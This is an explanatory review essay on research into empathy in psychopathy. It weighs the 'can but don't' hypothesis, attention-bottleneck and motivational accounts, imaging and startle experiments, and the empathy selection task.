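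Oberman's earlier work on the mu rhythm, a pattern of electrical activity in the brain, also concerns familiarity. Researchers noticed in the 1950s that this rhythm was blocked when a viewer identified with an active person on a screen. *Modulation of mu suppression in children with autism spectrum disorders* (Oberman, Ramachandran and Pineda, 2008) examined whether the rhythm's suppression in autistic children depends on how familiar they are with the person they are watching.

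The offenders' response when Meffert told them to empathise is hard to reconcile with a complete failure of empathy, unless that response was not empathy. These experiments also don't establish the contrast with autism. Meffert varied the instruction but not the familiarity of the people in the films, while Oberman, Ramachandran and Pineda studied familiarity. Offenders with psychopathy might also respond more to people they know, and autistic people might respond more when told to empathise. A fair comparison would vary both instruction and familiarity in both groups.

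Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola replied in the same journal. In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, published the same year, Keysers and Gazzola argue that the distinction is crucial for understanding both psychopathy and autism. So even the researchers who proposed the distinction do not treat a gap between ability and propensity as unique to psychopathy.

Direct comparisons suggest that psychopathy and autism overlap when nobody gives an instruction. In the Finnish experiment by Sun and colleagues, *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, the autistic men's movement and touch regions also responded less than those of the comparison group, but only to laughter and disgusted faces. The reduction for faces was larger in the offenders with psychopathy. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reports that people with strong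 autistic traits and people with strong psychopathic traits both caught fewer yawns than others, but only those with psychopathic traits were also less likely to catch itching. The link between autistic traits and yawning depended on eye gaze, so some people may have caught fewer yawns because they were looking elsewhere.

If a weak spontaneous response also occurs in autism, it cannot by itself explain the behaviour of people with psychopathy, because autism is not characterised by callousness and manipulation. How people act once they notice that someone is suffering may matter more than how readily their brains respond.

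### How reliable is the weak response during watching?

"Can but don't" also assumes that people with psychopathy respond weakly when they simply watch. Reviews of the imaging research give some reason to doubt this. *A comprehensive neuroimaging review of PCL-R defined psychopathy* (2017) looked for abnormalities in the paralimbic system, a set of connected regions that many theories of psychopathy emphasise, and found "diffuse and variable neural correlates". Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, pooled functional MRI studies because two decades of scanning had not produced a clear picture. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, found that most tests showed no relationship between psychopathy and the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the anterior cingulate lies.

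Readers of review articles may not get this impression. *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, in the MIT Press Reader, describes a project by Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and two colleagues. They compared the proportion of null findings in reviews with the proportion in the original studies to test whether reviewers select positive results and so make the field look more robust than it is.

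When Shane and Groat compared the change from watching to trying to feel more, the high scorers' activity rose by more than the others' only in the right visual cortex. But in their discussion they report that the high scorers had greater increases in the left insula, the amygdala and hippocampus on both sides, and several frontal regions. This longer list may come from a different comparison, with the trials in which people tried to feel less. A reviewer who relied on the discussion would record a much broader effect.

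However, null results from many small studies do not show that there is no difference. Studies could also disagree about individual regions but agree about the network they belong to. The reviews give more reason to doubt confident claims about particular regions than to doubt that any difference exists.

Unreliable differences can also produce the "can but don't" pattern, because they tend to shrink when researchers measure them again. Suppose that the true gap is 0.30 in every region, with or without an instruction, and that researchers select the regions where the gap is significant during watching. With 18 and 26 people, the gap in those regions will average about 0.76, because regions where chance inflated the gap are more likely to reach significance. When the same people return for an instructed run, the gap in those regions will average about 0.53 if the chance errors in the two runs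 correlate at .5, and 0.30 if they are unrelated. The instruction will seem to have removed roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the deficit even though it had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the regions in advance, as Shane and Groat did for their five, or by using one group of people to find the regions and another to test the instruction.

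## Is other people's distress missed because attention is elsewhere?

Suppose a man is carrying his sister's television out to a van to sell, and she starts to cry. Most people would find the crying hard to ignore. According to the attention account, a man high in psychopathy might keep walking because he barely notices it. His attention narrows very early to the goal of getting the television into the van, before he has taken in much else. His brain filters out his sister's face and voice because they have no bearing on that goal, so he processes too little of her distress to respond emotionally.

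This sequence could happen even if he is capable of the feeling. If a friend told him to stop and look at her, her distress would become part of what he was doing, and he might respond much as other people do. He might also notice her tears without prompting if they mattered to his plan, for example because she seemed about to call the police. The account can therefore explain how someone reads people well but still ignores their feelings.

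### How the account developed

The attention account began as a challenge to the idea that people with psychopathy lack fear. In 1957 David Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people an electric shock, and measured how much they sweated by how well their skin conducted electricity. People with psychopathy reacted less while they waited for the shock. Lykken thought this was because they were born less fearful. Most later studies also found a weaker response to threat, according to *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025), but researchers now dispute whether the cause is emotional.

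Joseph Newman and colleagues thought the cause was attention. Their response modulation hypothesis goes back to a 1980 paper by Gorenstein and Newman. Response modulation means briefly pausing what one is doing to take in and evaluate something unexpected. Someone who does this poorly will overlook threats of punishment, and neutral information too, while pursuing something else. Early evidence came from tasks in which people learn to hold back responses that bring punishment. Offenders with psychopathy did badly when they were focused on rewards, but the difference disappeared when avoiding punishment was the main task. If they simply lacked fear, they should have done badly in both cases.

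Hamilton, Hiatt Racer and Newman (2015), in *Impaired Integration in Psychopathy*, credit this hypothesis with being the first to explain why emotional deficits appear in some situations and not in others. However, nobody had linked it to a brain mechanism, and it could not easily explain weak responses to complex emotional material that people were already attending to.

The original hypothesis is that people with psychopathy fail to switch their attention to new information. In 2011 Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman proposed an "attention bottleneck" to explain why. On their account, once attention has settled on a goal, early selection blocks everything else, so the new information never gets far enough to prompt a switch. This can help when the other information is misleading. Zeier, Maxwell and Newman had people respond to a target while nearby items suggested a different answer. When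 a cue had already drawn attention to the target, these items interfered less with psychopathic participants than with others. Without the cue, they interfered normally. The bottleneck could also explain the trouble with complex material, because if information gets through one piece at a time, a person may lose some of it even when all of it is relevant.

Hamilton and colleagues then attributed the problem to the connections between brain networks rather than to attention. According to their impaired-integration theory, people with psychopathy have relatively few long-range connections in the brain, which makes it hard for them to combine different kinds of information quickly. This would explain both their narrow focus and their shallow emotional response, so there would be no need to choose between attention and emotion as explanations. If the theory is right, an instruction to empathise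 should help most with simple scenes, such as one hand slapping another, and less with a family quarrel, where an observer has to combine words, tone of voice and history.

Hamilton and colleagues concede that the basic claims of their theory still need evidence. Their theory is also harder to refute than the bottleneck theory, because a weak response fits it whether or not the person was paying attention.

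### Waiting for an electric shock

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and they blink harder if they are already afraid. Researchers can therefore measure fear by comparing how hard people blink when a shock may be coming and when they know they are safe. Newman and colleagues used this method with offenders in 2010. Those with psychopathy showed a normal fear response when they attended to the signal for the shock, but a weaker one when they attended to something else.

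The 2011 experiment by Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman added a test of timing. Participants saw a coloured box and a letter, one slightly before the other. A red box meant that a shock might follow, and a green box meant that it would not. In some blocks of trials participants had to report the colour of the box, and in others whether the letter was a capital. This gave four conditions:

| What participants reported | What appeared first | Did offenders with psychopathy show a weaker fear response? |
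| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour of the box | Box | No |
| Colour of the box | Letter | No |
| Case of the letter | Box | No |
| Case of the letter | Letter | Yes |

The deficit appeared only when participants were already working on the letter as the red box arrived. When the box came first, offenders with psychopathy responded to it normally, even though their task was still to report the letter. A general lack of fear would not produce this pattern, because a red box meant the same thing in every condition.

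Offenders high in both psychopathy and working memory also responded less to the threat when the box appeared first and their task concerned the letter. They seem to have kept the letter task in mind well enough to reduce the effect of the red box. Some of the narrowing of attention may therefore depend on how firmly a person holds a goal in mind, and not only on what he sees first.

Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2013), in *The interplay of attention and emotion*, repeated the task in a mobile scanner on the grounds of a Wisconsin prison, with 24 prisoners who had psychopathy and 25 who did not. Either the letter or the box appeared alone for a fifth of a second before the other was added, and a shock followed one red box in five. Activity in the right amygdala differed between the groups only when the prisoners had to attend to the letter and it appeared first. In that condition,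 the prisoners with psychopathy also had more activity in left prefrontal areas involved in selective attention. The more activity they had in those areas, the less they tended to have in the amygdala (correlations of −.44 to −.73), while the other prisoners showed no significant relationship. Larson and colleagues concluded that focusing strongly on the letter task limits the response to the threat. But they measured both regions at the same time, so we cannot tell from the correlations which affected which.

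The comparison group's responses are a bigger problem. In the condition where the groups differed, these prisoners' amygdala signal was practically the same for red boxes (−0.023 per cent) as for green ones (−0.022). The prisoners with psychopathy had a lower signal for red boxes (−0.108) than for green ones (−0.010). So the comparison group did not show a fear response that the prisoners with psychopathy lacked. It did not respond noticeably more to danger than to safety in any of the four conditions.

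Larson and colleagues had not expected this. They point out that the amygdala often fails to respond in experiments of this kind, that demanding tasks dampen its response, and that the startle experiment had produced nearly the same differences between groups. This is a fair defence, but it means the scan findings depend on the startle results and add rather little to them.

A different kind of experiment also counts against a fixed inability to feel fear. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (2016), people learned that one signal predicted something unpleasant, and amygdala activity differed more between signals in psychopathic people than in others. Skin responses to the signal were clear in "primary" psychopaths, who are usually low in anxiety, but weak in "secondary" psychopaths.

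### When the emotion is in the picture

People usually see distress as part of a scene they are already looking at for another reason, rather than as a separate signal like a red box. In *Differentiating emotional processing and attention in psychopathy with functional neuroimaging*, Anderson, Steele and colleagues (2017) came closer to this situation. They showed 120 prisoners neutral and unpleasant pictures, including sad scenes and people being harmed, for 0.4 seconds each. In the first run, the prisoners decided whether each picture showed an indoor or outdoor scene. In the second, with new pictures, they decided whether each one was emotional.

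Emotional pictures normally produce extra activity in visual areas of the brain. During the indoor-or-outdoor task, this extra activity was smaller in men with higher PCL-R scores, especially those with more of the callous traits in Factor 1. When the task was to judge emotion, the reduction disappeared, and higher scorers had more activity than others in several areas, including the insula. So far, these results fit the attention account well.

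The amygdala results do not fit the attention account. Men with higher scores on Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial traits, had more amygdala activity in response to emotional pictures when judging whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and less in the left amygdala when judging emotion. If the attention account were right, this pattern should be reversed. Total PCL-R scores had no significant relationship with amygdala activity in either task, although Larson and colleagues had found a difference between high and low scorers.

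The extra activity that high scorers showed when they judged emotion also has more than one possible explanation. Anderson and colleagues had expected some compensation, meaning that people high in psychopathy would have to work harder to process what others process easily. If that is what happened, paying attention helped these men reach the right answer but did not make their response normal. Their psychopathy scores were unrelated to how quickly they responded and not reliably related to how they classified the pictures.

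Anderson and colleagues, citing reviews that include a 2015 meta-analysis by Smith and Lilienfeld, note that behavioural tests of attention have also given inconsistent results, especially tests in which people have to keep shifting their attention. This is a problem for the response modulation hypothesis, which proposes a difficulty in shifting attention. It is less of a problem for the bottleneck, which concerns what people take in once they have settled on a goal. But Newman co-authored the 2010, 2011 and 2013 experiments, so the best evidence for the bottleneck comes largely from the people who proposed it.

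### Seeing a room from someone else's side

In the startle experiments, the red box signalled that the person looking at it might get a shock. A man could be capable of fearing a shock to his own ankle without caring about a shock to someone else's. Using the attention account to explain low empathy therefore requires evidence that people with psychopathy also overlook what is happening to others.

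Baskin-Sommers looked for this in a 2018 experiment with Lindsey Drayton and Laurie Santos. She assessed 106 men in a Connecticut prison. According to an Atlantic article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, 22 had psychopathy, 28 did not, and the rest fell in between.

The men saw pictures of a room with a human figure, or avatar, in the middle and red dots on the walls. If one dot was in front of the avatar and another was behind it, the participant saw two dots but the avatar could see only one. On each trial, participants had to confirm how many dots either they or the avatar could see.

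People who answer for the avatar are slower when there are dots behind it, because the two dots they see themselves interfere with their answer (egocentric interference). People are also slower to say how many dots *they* can see if the avatar would see a different number, although its view is now irrelevant (altercentric interference). The passage that Isegoria reproduces from the same article describes this second effect as a sign of how readily humans take other perspectives.

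When the men with psychopathy answered for the avatar, their own view interfered in the usual way, though they could still answer correctly. But when they answered for themselves, the avatar's view did not slow them down as it usually does. The men who were least affected also tended to have more assault charges. Baskin-Sommers's explanation is that psychopaths seem able to consider others' thoughts, but only when they have a specific goal (Medical Xpress, 2018).

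The same "can but don't" pattern appears here in response times, so this evidence does not depend on interpreting a brain scan. The task is not a direct test of empathy, though, because a person can work out how many dots somebody sees without caring about that person.

### Mind-reading or following a pointer?

Altercentric interference is small, typically about 50 milliseconds, and psychologists disagree about its cause. *Submentalizing* (Gardner and Thorn, 2024) sets out two explanations. One is that people automatically work out what the avatar can see and then confuse it with what they see themselves. The other is that participants look at the wall the avatar faces, so they take longer to find a dot on the opposite wall. Arrows slow people down in much the same way. So can a desk fan, depending on which way it points, presumably without participants working out what the fan can see.

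Researchers have tried several times to settle the matter by blocking the avatar's view with a barrier or opaque goggles, so that it still faces the wall but cannot see the dots. These experiments have produced conflicting results.

Gardner and Thorn changed the order of events instead. In the original task, participants see a number, then the room, and decide whether they match, so the avatar directs their attention while they count. In the new version, the room came first and the number last. When the two views differed, participants were 83 milliseconds slower with the original order but 7 milliseconds faster with the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Gardner and Thorn estimated that attention accounted for about 92 per cent of the original effect, though by these averages it would account for all of it.

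Participants still made more errors when the views differed. But arrows caused these errors too, and the errors depended on participants having to switch between their own view and the avatar's. Gardner and Thorn therefore found no independent evidence of automatic mind-reading, and they list Drayton's study among those whose method their findings call into question.

If the delay reflects mind-reading, Drayton's offenders failed to work out the avatar's view when they had no reason to, which is close to the evidence needed to support the attention account. If the delay occurs because the avatar directs attention as an arrow would, the offenders were only less distracted by the direction it faced. That would still fit the bottleneck theory, which is about ignoring whatever is irrelevant to the task, but it would reveal no more about empathy than the same result with arrows.

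The normal egocentric interference is hard to explain on either account. When the question is about the avatar, the participant's own view is irrelevant, so a strong filter should reduce its effect too. Perhaps the filter cannot block it because the participant has to look at the room to answer. If that is not the reason, the offenders' insensitivity is specific to other people, and a general attention problem does not explain it.

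If the filter is general, people high in psychopathic traits should be less affected both by where a face is looking and by where an arrow points. In *Psychopathy and gaze cueing*, Garofalo, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe a 2015 experiment by Dawel and colleagues in which people with more callous traits were less affected by both. In their own experiment with 65 men from the community and the University of Amsterdam, psychopathic traits had no significant relationship with either effect. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a correlation weaker than about .34.

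The attention account also assumes that people with psychopathy can read minds reasonably well when they try. Recent results conflict on this too. A 2023 meta-analysis by Song and colleagues linked psychopathic traits to worse mind-reading. Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, object that many of the usual tests are unsuitable, some because people can pass them using simpler processes such as orienting. They asked 92 healthy adults about the thoughts and feelings of characters in a film, and those who scored higher on meanness made fewer mistakes. But the average meanness score was 44 and the highest was 57, which is odd for healthy volunteers who were mostly young women. The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

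Drayton's result also leaves open why the offenders ignored the avatar. Roberts, McCrory and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking about Others' Minds*, take it to mean that people with psychopathy adopt another's perspective only when it is useful to them. That description would fit whether they choose to ignore the perspective or their attention filters it out.

### When the distress is the task

If inattention were the whole explanation, the difference between people with and without psychopathy should disappear when their task is to consider someone else's emotion. Deming, Dargis and colleagues showed 94 prisoners pictures of two people, one with their face covered, and asked them to choose the emotion the hidden face would show. Overall, psychopathy was unrelated to brain activity during this task, which favours the attention account. But when the hidden emotion was fear, prisoners with higher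 psychopathy scores had weaker activity. According to PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* (2021), Deming found this surprising because the higher scorers also had difficulty identifying happiness and sadness.

Fearful expressions may not be a special case in psychopathy. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (2024) compared how quickly 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without it responded to different facial expressions. The data were about five times as likely if the expressions affected both groups alike as if they did not. The size of the fear effect was also unrelated to PCL-R scores (r = −.04). Both results could be right, because this experiment measured reaction times and Deming's measured brain activity. But a deficit that appears in brain activity and not in behaviour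 is a less convincing explanation of how people behave.

A 2025 review, *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, covers seven functional MRI studies of emotional faces. Participants judged the emotion in three of the studies and did a different task in the other four. Six of the seven found reduced activity in people higher in psychopathy, so at least two of the three studies where participants judged the emotion must have found it. The review uses a generous standard, counting reductions linked to either total scores or subscales. Even so, on the attention account we would expect few reductions in studies where participants had to attend to the emotion.

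The most direct conflict comes from a 2024 experiment, *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*. Researchers showed 100 female undergraduates pictures of injuries and recorded an electrical brain response that reflects sustained attention to things that matter to the viewer. They told the students to imagine that the injury was either their own or somebody else's. More callous students had a weaker response when they imagined somebody else being injured, but not when they imagined being injured themselves.

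If inattention explains the gap, telling people to imagine another person's injury should shrink it, but here a gap remained despite the instruction. The brain response is itself a sign of attention, so the callous students' attention may have kept drifting from the other person. That would still leave unexplained why it drifted only when the injury was someone else's. The participants were students, not offenders. The experiment also had no condition in which they simply watched, so it cannot show whether the instruction helped at all.

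### Does distress fail to catch their attention?

People may also overlook distress because it means little to them, in which case the lack of feeling would cause the lack of attention. We usually notice things that matter to us. A parent, for example, can hear her own baby crying through noise that drowns out other sounds. If someone feels little when another person cries, the crying will not distract him from what he is doing.

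*Emotional attentional capture in children with conduct problems* describes two experiments by Kimonis and colleagues which suggest that distress in particular draws less attention. Children briefly saw two pictures, and then a dot appeared where one of them had been. People find the dot faster if it replaces a picture that has caught their attention. Children who were both aggressive and high in psychopathic traits sped up less than others when the dot replaced a picture of distress, such as a crying child. They did not differ from others for pictures of an attacking dog or a kitten, although a general filter on attention should have weakened the effect of those pictures too. Among young people in custody, those who were callous and aggressive also sped up less for pictures of distress.

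In studies of eye movements, young people with psychopathic traits look at emotional faces in unusual ways and often pay less attention to the eyes, according to a 2024 review, *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*. Telling children with conduct problems and callous traits to look at the eyes temporarily corrected their poor recognition of fear, according to *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes*.

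This is weaker support for the attention account than it appears, because the same instruction also worked for patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. People can therefore improve when instructed despite serious damage to a region involved in emotion. The amygdala may normally help direct our gaze to other people's eyes, and an instruction can direct it there instead. Moul, Killcross and Dadds proposed something similar for psychopathy in 2012. In their model, as Hamilton and colleagues describe it, low activity in one part of the amygdala makes people less likely to shift their attention automatically to things that matter.

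A lack of feeling for others does not easily explain two other results, however. Zeier's offenders were less distracted by items with no emotional content. PsyPost also describes an experiment in which 168 prisoners pressed a button whenever they heard a particular high-pitched tone. Psychopathy was associated with abnormal activity in several brain regions involved in attention, although the task involved no one's distress. People with psychopathy may well have both an unusually narrow focus and a weak response to distress, in proportions that vary from person to person. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026) suggests that their emotional problems may arise through several processes rather than a single deficit.

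### What else was there to attend to?

Hamilton and colleagues cite Meffert's experiment as support for the bottleneck. The effect of the instruction fits that account, but the weak response during ordinary watching is harder to explain. In the startle experiments, offenders with psychopathy responded normally unless they were already busy with something else. Meffert's offenders had nothing to do but watch, and the hands were the only thing on the screen. Shane and Groat's participants also had nothing else to attend to in the trials where they simply watched unpleasant pictures.

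The offenders may have had a goal the researchers didn't know about, such as working out how the films were made or planning what to say to their lawyer. Or they may have watched the hands closely without considering what the movements meant to the people involved. Both are possible, but neither experiment identified such a goal. If a man's weak response is the only evidence that his attention was elsewhere, it is circular to explain the response by his inattention.

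## Do people with psychopathic traits choose not to empathise?

According to the motivational account, the man taking his sister's television to the van may have heard her crying but avoided sharing her distress, because it would make him feel terrible and he might take the television back inside. The account gives a similar reason for the weak responses of Meffert's offenders. Nothing else was competing for their attention, but they had nothing to gain from feeling what two strangers felt until an experimenter asked them to try.

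### Reasons to avoid other people's feelings

In *Empathy* (2014), the psychologist Jamil Zaki tried to explain why empathy often seems automatic yet depends so much on the situation. People who watch a tightrope walker wobble twist their own bodies without meaning to, but they feel much less for someone in a rival team's shirt. Zaki argued that people want to share others' feelings in some situations and to avoid sharing them in others.

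He lists three reasons to avoid empathy. Sharing someone's suffering is unpleasant, can lead us to give up money or time, and makes competing with them harder. He also lists three reasons to seek it out: happiness is pleasant to share, feeling with people brings us closer to them, and empathy makes us look good to others and to ourselves.

People can act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter. In 1988 Pancer left a charity appeal on an unstaffed table in a busy university walkway, and passers-by kept further away when it showed a suffering child than when it showed a healthy one. People can also turn their attention towards or away from someone's feelings, or reappraise those feelings, for instance by deciding that the person is exaggerating or deserves what happened. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo found that prison guards, and especially executioners, play down the suffering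 of inmates on death row.

Zaki does not require a choice about empathy to be deliberate. Motives can work without our noticing them, and they can prevent a feeling from starting as well as dampen it later. His example is an emergency-room doctor who has to hold back her feelings when she first sees a gruesome wound. By her thousandth patient she no longer needs to, because her long-term goals have changed her automatic response. When doctors look at pictures of needles piercing people, their brain responses are already weaker than usual after about a tenth of a second, which seems too fast for a deliberate decision.

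An offender's lack of response can be quick and look automatic and still have a motive. It is, however, a choice only in a loose sense. A doctor's reasons can explain how she came to react so little to wounds, but she does not decide how to react each time she sees a patient.

The motivational account also overlaps with the attention account, because looking away is one way to avoid empathy. Both can describe the man on the stairs. On the attention account, he does not take in his sister's crying because it is irrelevant to his goal, while on the motivational account he avoids attending to it because it threatens his goal.

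Combining Zaki's six motives with his three methods gives 18 predictions, and he sorted existing studies under them. At least 30 studies support some of the predictions, such as that people interpret a rival group's feelings in ways that reduce empathy. But he knew of none that directly tested whether people enter emotional situations to look good. Existing results supported most of the predictions that had been tested, but many of these results came from research on something else, such as prejudice or charity, and Zaki fitted them to his theory afterwards.

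### Applying the theory to psychopathy

Zaki suggests that people with psychopathy may have unusually weak reasons to empathise or unusually strong reasons to avoid it. He cites Meffert's experiment and two studies of behaviour. Arbuckle and Cunningham found that people who reported more psychopathic traits were less helpful towards strangers, but not towards members of their own group. Gervais and colleagues found that such people were more likely to betray a partner in a game only if the partner was irritating or had little in common with them. Someone who could not care about anybody might be expected to treat every partner equally badly, but a person can also cooperate with a useful partner without feeling anything for them.

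Zaki allows that a person may lack both the motivation and the ability to empathise. A child with little interest in other people's feelings may avoid emotional situations and so get less practice at understanding and responding to those feelings. Years later, he may find it hard to empathise even when he wants to. If this is right, evidence that some adults with psychopathy cannot respond normally would not show that motivation was unimportant, because a lack of motivation might have caused the inability.

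In *A Motivational Framework for Psychopathy* (2020), Lindsay Groat and Matthew Shane propose that the condition as a whole comes from "more strategic, motivated processes" rather than from a basic deficit. They contrast this with two kinds of deficit theory. One, roughly the affective-deficit account, attributes psychopathy to a basic insensitivity to emotional or unpleasant information. The other, roughly the attention account, attributes it to a basic inability to divide mental resources well in complex situations.

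Groat and Shane can accept that people with psychopathy respond weakly or attend narrowly, but they reject the claim that an incapacity explains why. They reinterpret some of the best-supported features of psychopathy in terms of motives. This is useful, but showing that a theory fits a known finding is much easier than predicting a new one, and they accept that their ideas need testing. They had also acknowledged, in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, that their scanner results were broadly consistent with Newman's attention theory.

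The shift in thinking extends beyond empathy. Foteini Spantidaki Kyriazi (2021), in *A motivational perspective of psychopathic traits*, describes it as a move from asking what psychopathic people lack to asking what they want. For example, researchers have often noted that people high in psychopathic traits struggle to control their anger, but some may not try very hard, because they enjoy being angry or find that it wins arguments. She says that little is known about their motives, and that most of this knowledge comes from questionnaires.

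It is unclear what motive would keep people with psychopathy from empathising. People usually turn away from someone's pain because sharing it hurts, so a person who feels little when others suffer has little to avoid. A strong wish to avoid that pain would be evidence that they feel it. A wish to avoid costs better explains the lack of empathy in the stolen television example than in the scanner, where feeling for a pair of hands would not have cost the offenders any money.

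It is more plausible that people with psychopathic traits lack reasons to seek empathy. People who don't want to be close to others, and don't mind looking callous, gain little by empathising. But this doesn't explain why closeness means so little to them. One possible reason is that they feel little in response to other people, as the affective-deficit account claims.

Empathy could also cost something even in a scanner, because it takes effort.

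### Two decks of cards

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), developed the empathy selection task to test whether people avoid the effort of empathising when they are free to. On each trial, a participant picks one of two decks of cards on a screen and then sees a photograph of a person. After picking the empathy deck, the participant has to try to feel what the person is feeling and write a sentence about that person's experiences; after picking the other, they have to stay detached and write a sentence about the person's age and gender. In most versions, participants must wait ten seconds before submitting an answer, so picking the easier deck saves little time. Over the usual 40 trials, someone with no preference would pick the empathy deck about half the time.

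Participants picked the empathy deck on 33 per cent of trials in the first study and 26 per cent in the second, both of which used photographs of child refugees. But a child's age and gender are easier to write down than a child's feelings, so people may have been avoiding a harder writing exercise. In the third study, which used angry adult faces, both decks asked for three words about the person's emotion. The only intended difference was that one deck also asked participants to share the emotion. They picked that deck 41 per cent of the time, still reliably less than half.

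Across 11 studies with 1,204 online participants, people chose empathy on about 36 per cent of trials. The odds of choosing it fell by about 2 per cent with each additional trial, which would cut them by more than half over 40 trials. People avoided sharing the feelings of smiling strangers about as often as those of angry or sad ones, so they were not just protecting themselves from distress. When Cameron and colleagues asked 206 participants to imagine being paid, an empathy trial had to offer about 39 cents more than the alternative, out of two dollars, to be equally attractive.

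These were ordinary adults. If most people prefer not to share a stranger's feelings, that preference cannot by itself explain psychopathy. People high in psychopathic traits would have to avoid empathy more often than others, or for different reasons.

### Is effort the reason?

After the task, participants rated the empathy deck as harder and more frustrating, and thought they had done worse with it. Those who found it more effortful chose it less often (a correlation of −.23), and those who felt more successful at it chose it more often (.39). Participants' sense of how well they had done therefore predicted their choices better than how effortful they found the deck.

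Cameron and colleagues then tried to change how good people thought they were at empathy. Before the main trials, participants practised with both decks and received false feedback. One group heard that they had been right on every empathy trial and were better at empathy than 95 per cent of people, but had been right on only half of the other trials and were about average at those. The second group heard the reverse. In two experiments, the first group chose the empathy deck on 48 and 51 per cent of trials, compared with 22 and 33 per cent in the second group.

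This is the best evidence that people's beliefs about empathy affect whether they choose it. Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it is mentally demanding. However, the feedback changed how people saw both decks. Those told they were excellent at empathy were also told they were mediocre at describing faces, so they may have chosen the empathy deck more often partly to avoid the other one. People also tend to like doing what they are good at, even when it is hard work.

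The last of the 11 studies has a similar weakness. Participants had to empathise for 3 seconds if they picked one deck and 10 seconds if they picked the other, and they picked the longer one only 38 per cent of the time. Cameron and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer less empathy to more. But picking the shorter deck also saved seven seconds a trial, or nearly five minutes over the whole task, which matters to online workers who want to finish quickly. The two decks upset people almost equally (6.05 against 5.88 on a nine-point scale).

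Participants who more often chose the longer deck said they would donate more to a children's charity (a correlation of .32). This fits Keysers and Gazzola's hypothesis that the propensity to empathise predicts costly helping, although participants did not have to donate any money.

The findings on feeling successful suggest that people with psychopathic traits might avoid empathy because they expect to be bad at it. In Utanğaç and Lander's study, people high in these traits described themselves as bad at understanding others, although they did about as well on the test as other participants. If they also think they are bad at sharing feelings, they may not try. An instruction to empathise would remove that choice. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, which would require measuring both confidence and choice.

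### How far can the task be trusted?

To compare people with different levels of psychopathic traits, researchers need a task that gives a person roughly the same score each time. Scores on the version with angry faces were fairly stable when people repeated it after two weeks. Agreement between the two sessions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was .67 for 47 people online and .65 for 42 students. Scores on the usual empathy questionnaires are more stable, with agreement of around .80.

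That instability makes real relationships look weaker. If the true correlation between psychopathic traits and choosing empathy were −.30, such a study would show a correlation of about −.24, even with a perfect measure of the traits. Researchers would then need about 130 participants, rather than 85, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

The meaning of a low score is also uncertain. The students chose empathy more often than the online participants (42 per cent of trials compared with 31 per cent), but the two groups did not differ on the empathy questionnaires. The most likely explanation is that people who earn money by completing many short tasks online try to save effort. A person high in impulsive and irresponsible traits might also pick the easier deck out of laziness rather than reluctance to share feelings. To rule this out, researchers would have to give participants a similar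 choice between two tasks unrelated to empathy.

People with brain damage who did the task were not unusually reluctant to empathise, according to *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* and *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. Nobody appears to have published results from offenders diagnosed with psychopathy. The evidence on psychopathic traits comes from other groups and, in part, from a different task.

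### What students high in psychopathic traits choose

*High Psychopathic Trait Individuals' Decisions to Empathize are Influenced by Power Dynamics* reports on 158 students at a Canadian university. They filled in questionnaires about their psychopathic traits and their reasons for empathising, then did the Empathic Choice Task. On each trial they read about people in some situation and chose to empathise for the other person's benefit, empathise for their own benefit, or just observe. The researchers call the first two choices "virtuous" and "non-virtuous" empathy.

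The students chose to empathise on 74 per cent of trials, and those with more psychopathic traits did so about as often as the rest. This counts against the idea that psychopathic traits make people choose not to empathise. But the researchers had predicted the result, because in their version of the motivational account, people high in these traits empathise as often as others but for more selfish reasons.

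The 74 per cent figure is hard to compare with Cameron's 36 per cent because the tasks differ. Two of the three options in the Empathic Choice Task involve empathy, so a student who picked at random would "empathise" 67 per cent of the time. The students also read about a situation, whereas Cameron's participants mostly saw a face without any description. In a supplementary study in which Cameron and colleagues also described events, participants preferred empathy to detachment.

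In the Empathic Choice Task, students only said whether they would empathise and did not then have to do it. In the empathy selection task, someone who picks the empathy deck at least has to write about the person's feelings. Since "merely observe" is not a very flattering answer, the students may all have given the answer that made them look kind. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about .22, so a modest link between psychopathic traits and choosing to observe could still exist.

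The researchers' second prediction, that students high in psychopathic traits would empathise for more selfish reasons, mostly failed. Total scores for psychopathic traits were unrelated to how often students chose to empathise for their own benefit or for the other person's. But some individual traits were linked to these choices. For example, students high in "Machiavellian egocentricity", a ruthless kind of self-interest, more often chose to empathise for their own benefit.

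In questionnaires, however, students high in psychopathic traits reported more selfish reasons for empathising. The higher their traits, the less their answers matched their choices in the task. The researchers suggest that these students may have lied, lacked insight into themselves, or tried to make a good impression during the task. O'Connell (2018), in *Beyond prosocial motivations to empathize*, had found a similar pattern with another questionnaire. People higher in psychopathic traits reported more antisocial motives for showing concern, but not fewer kind ones. So in self-reports, selfish motives seem to add to the usual ones.

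Students high in psychopathic traits more often chose to empathise for the other person's benefit when that person had power over them, and for their own benefit when they had the power themselves. For example, such a student might comfort a professor after bad news but ask a nervous first-year about his troubles in order to make use of them. The researchers suggest that being kind to powerful people may bring useful connections, while understanding weaker people may make it easier to exploit them.

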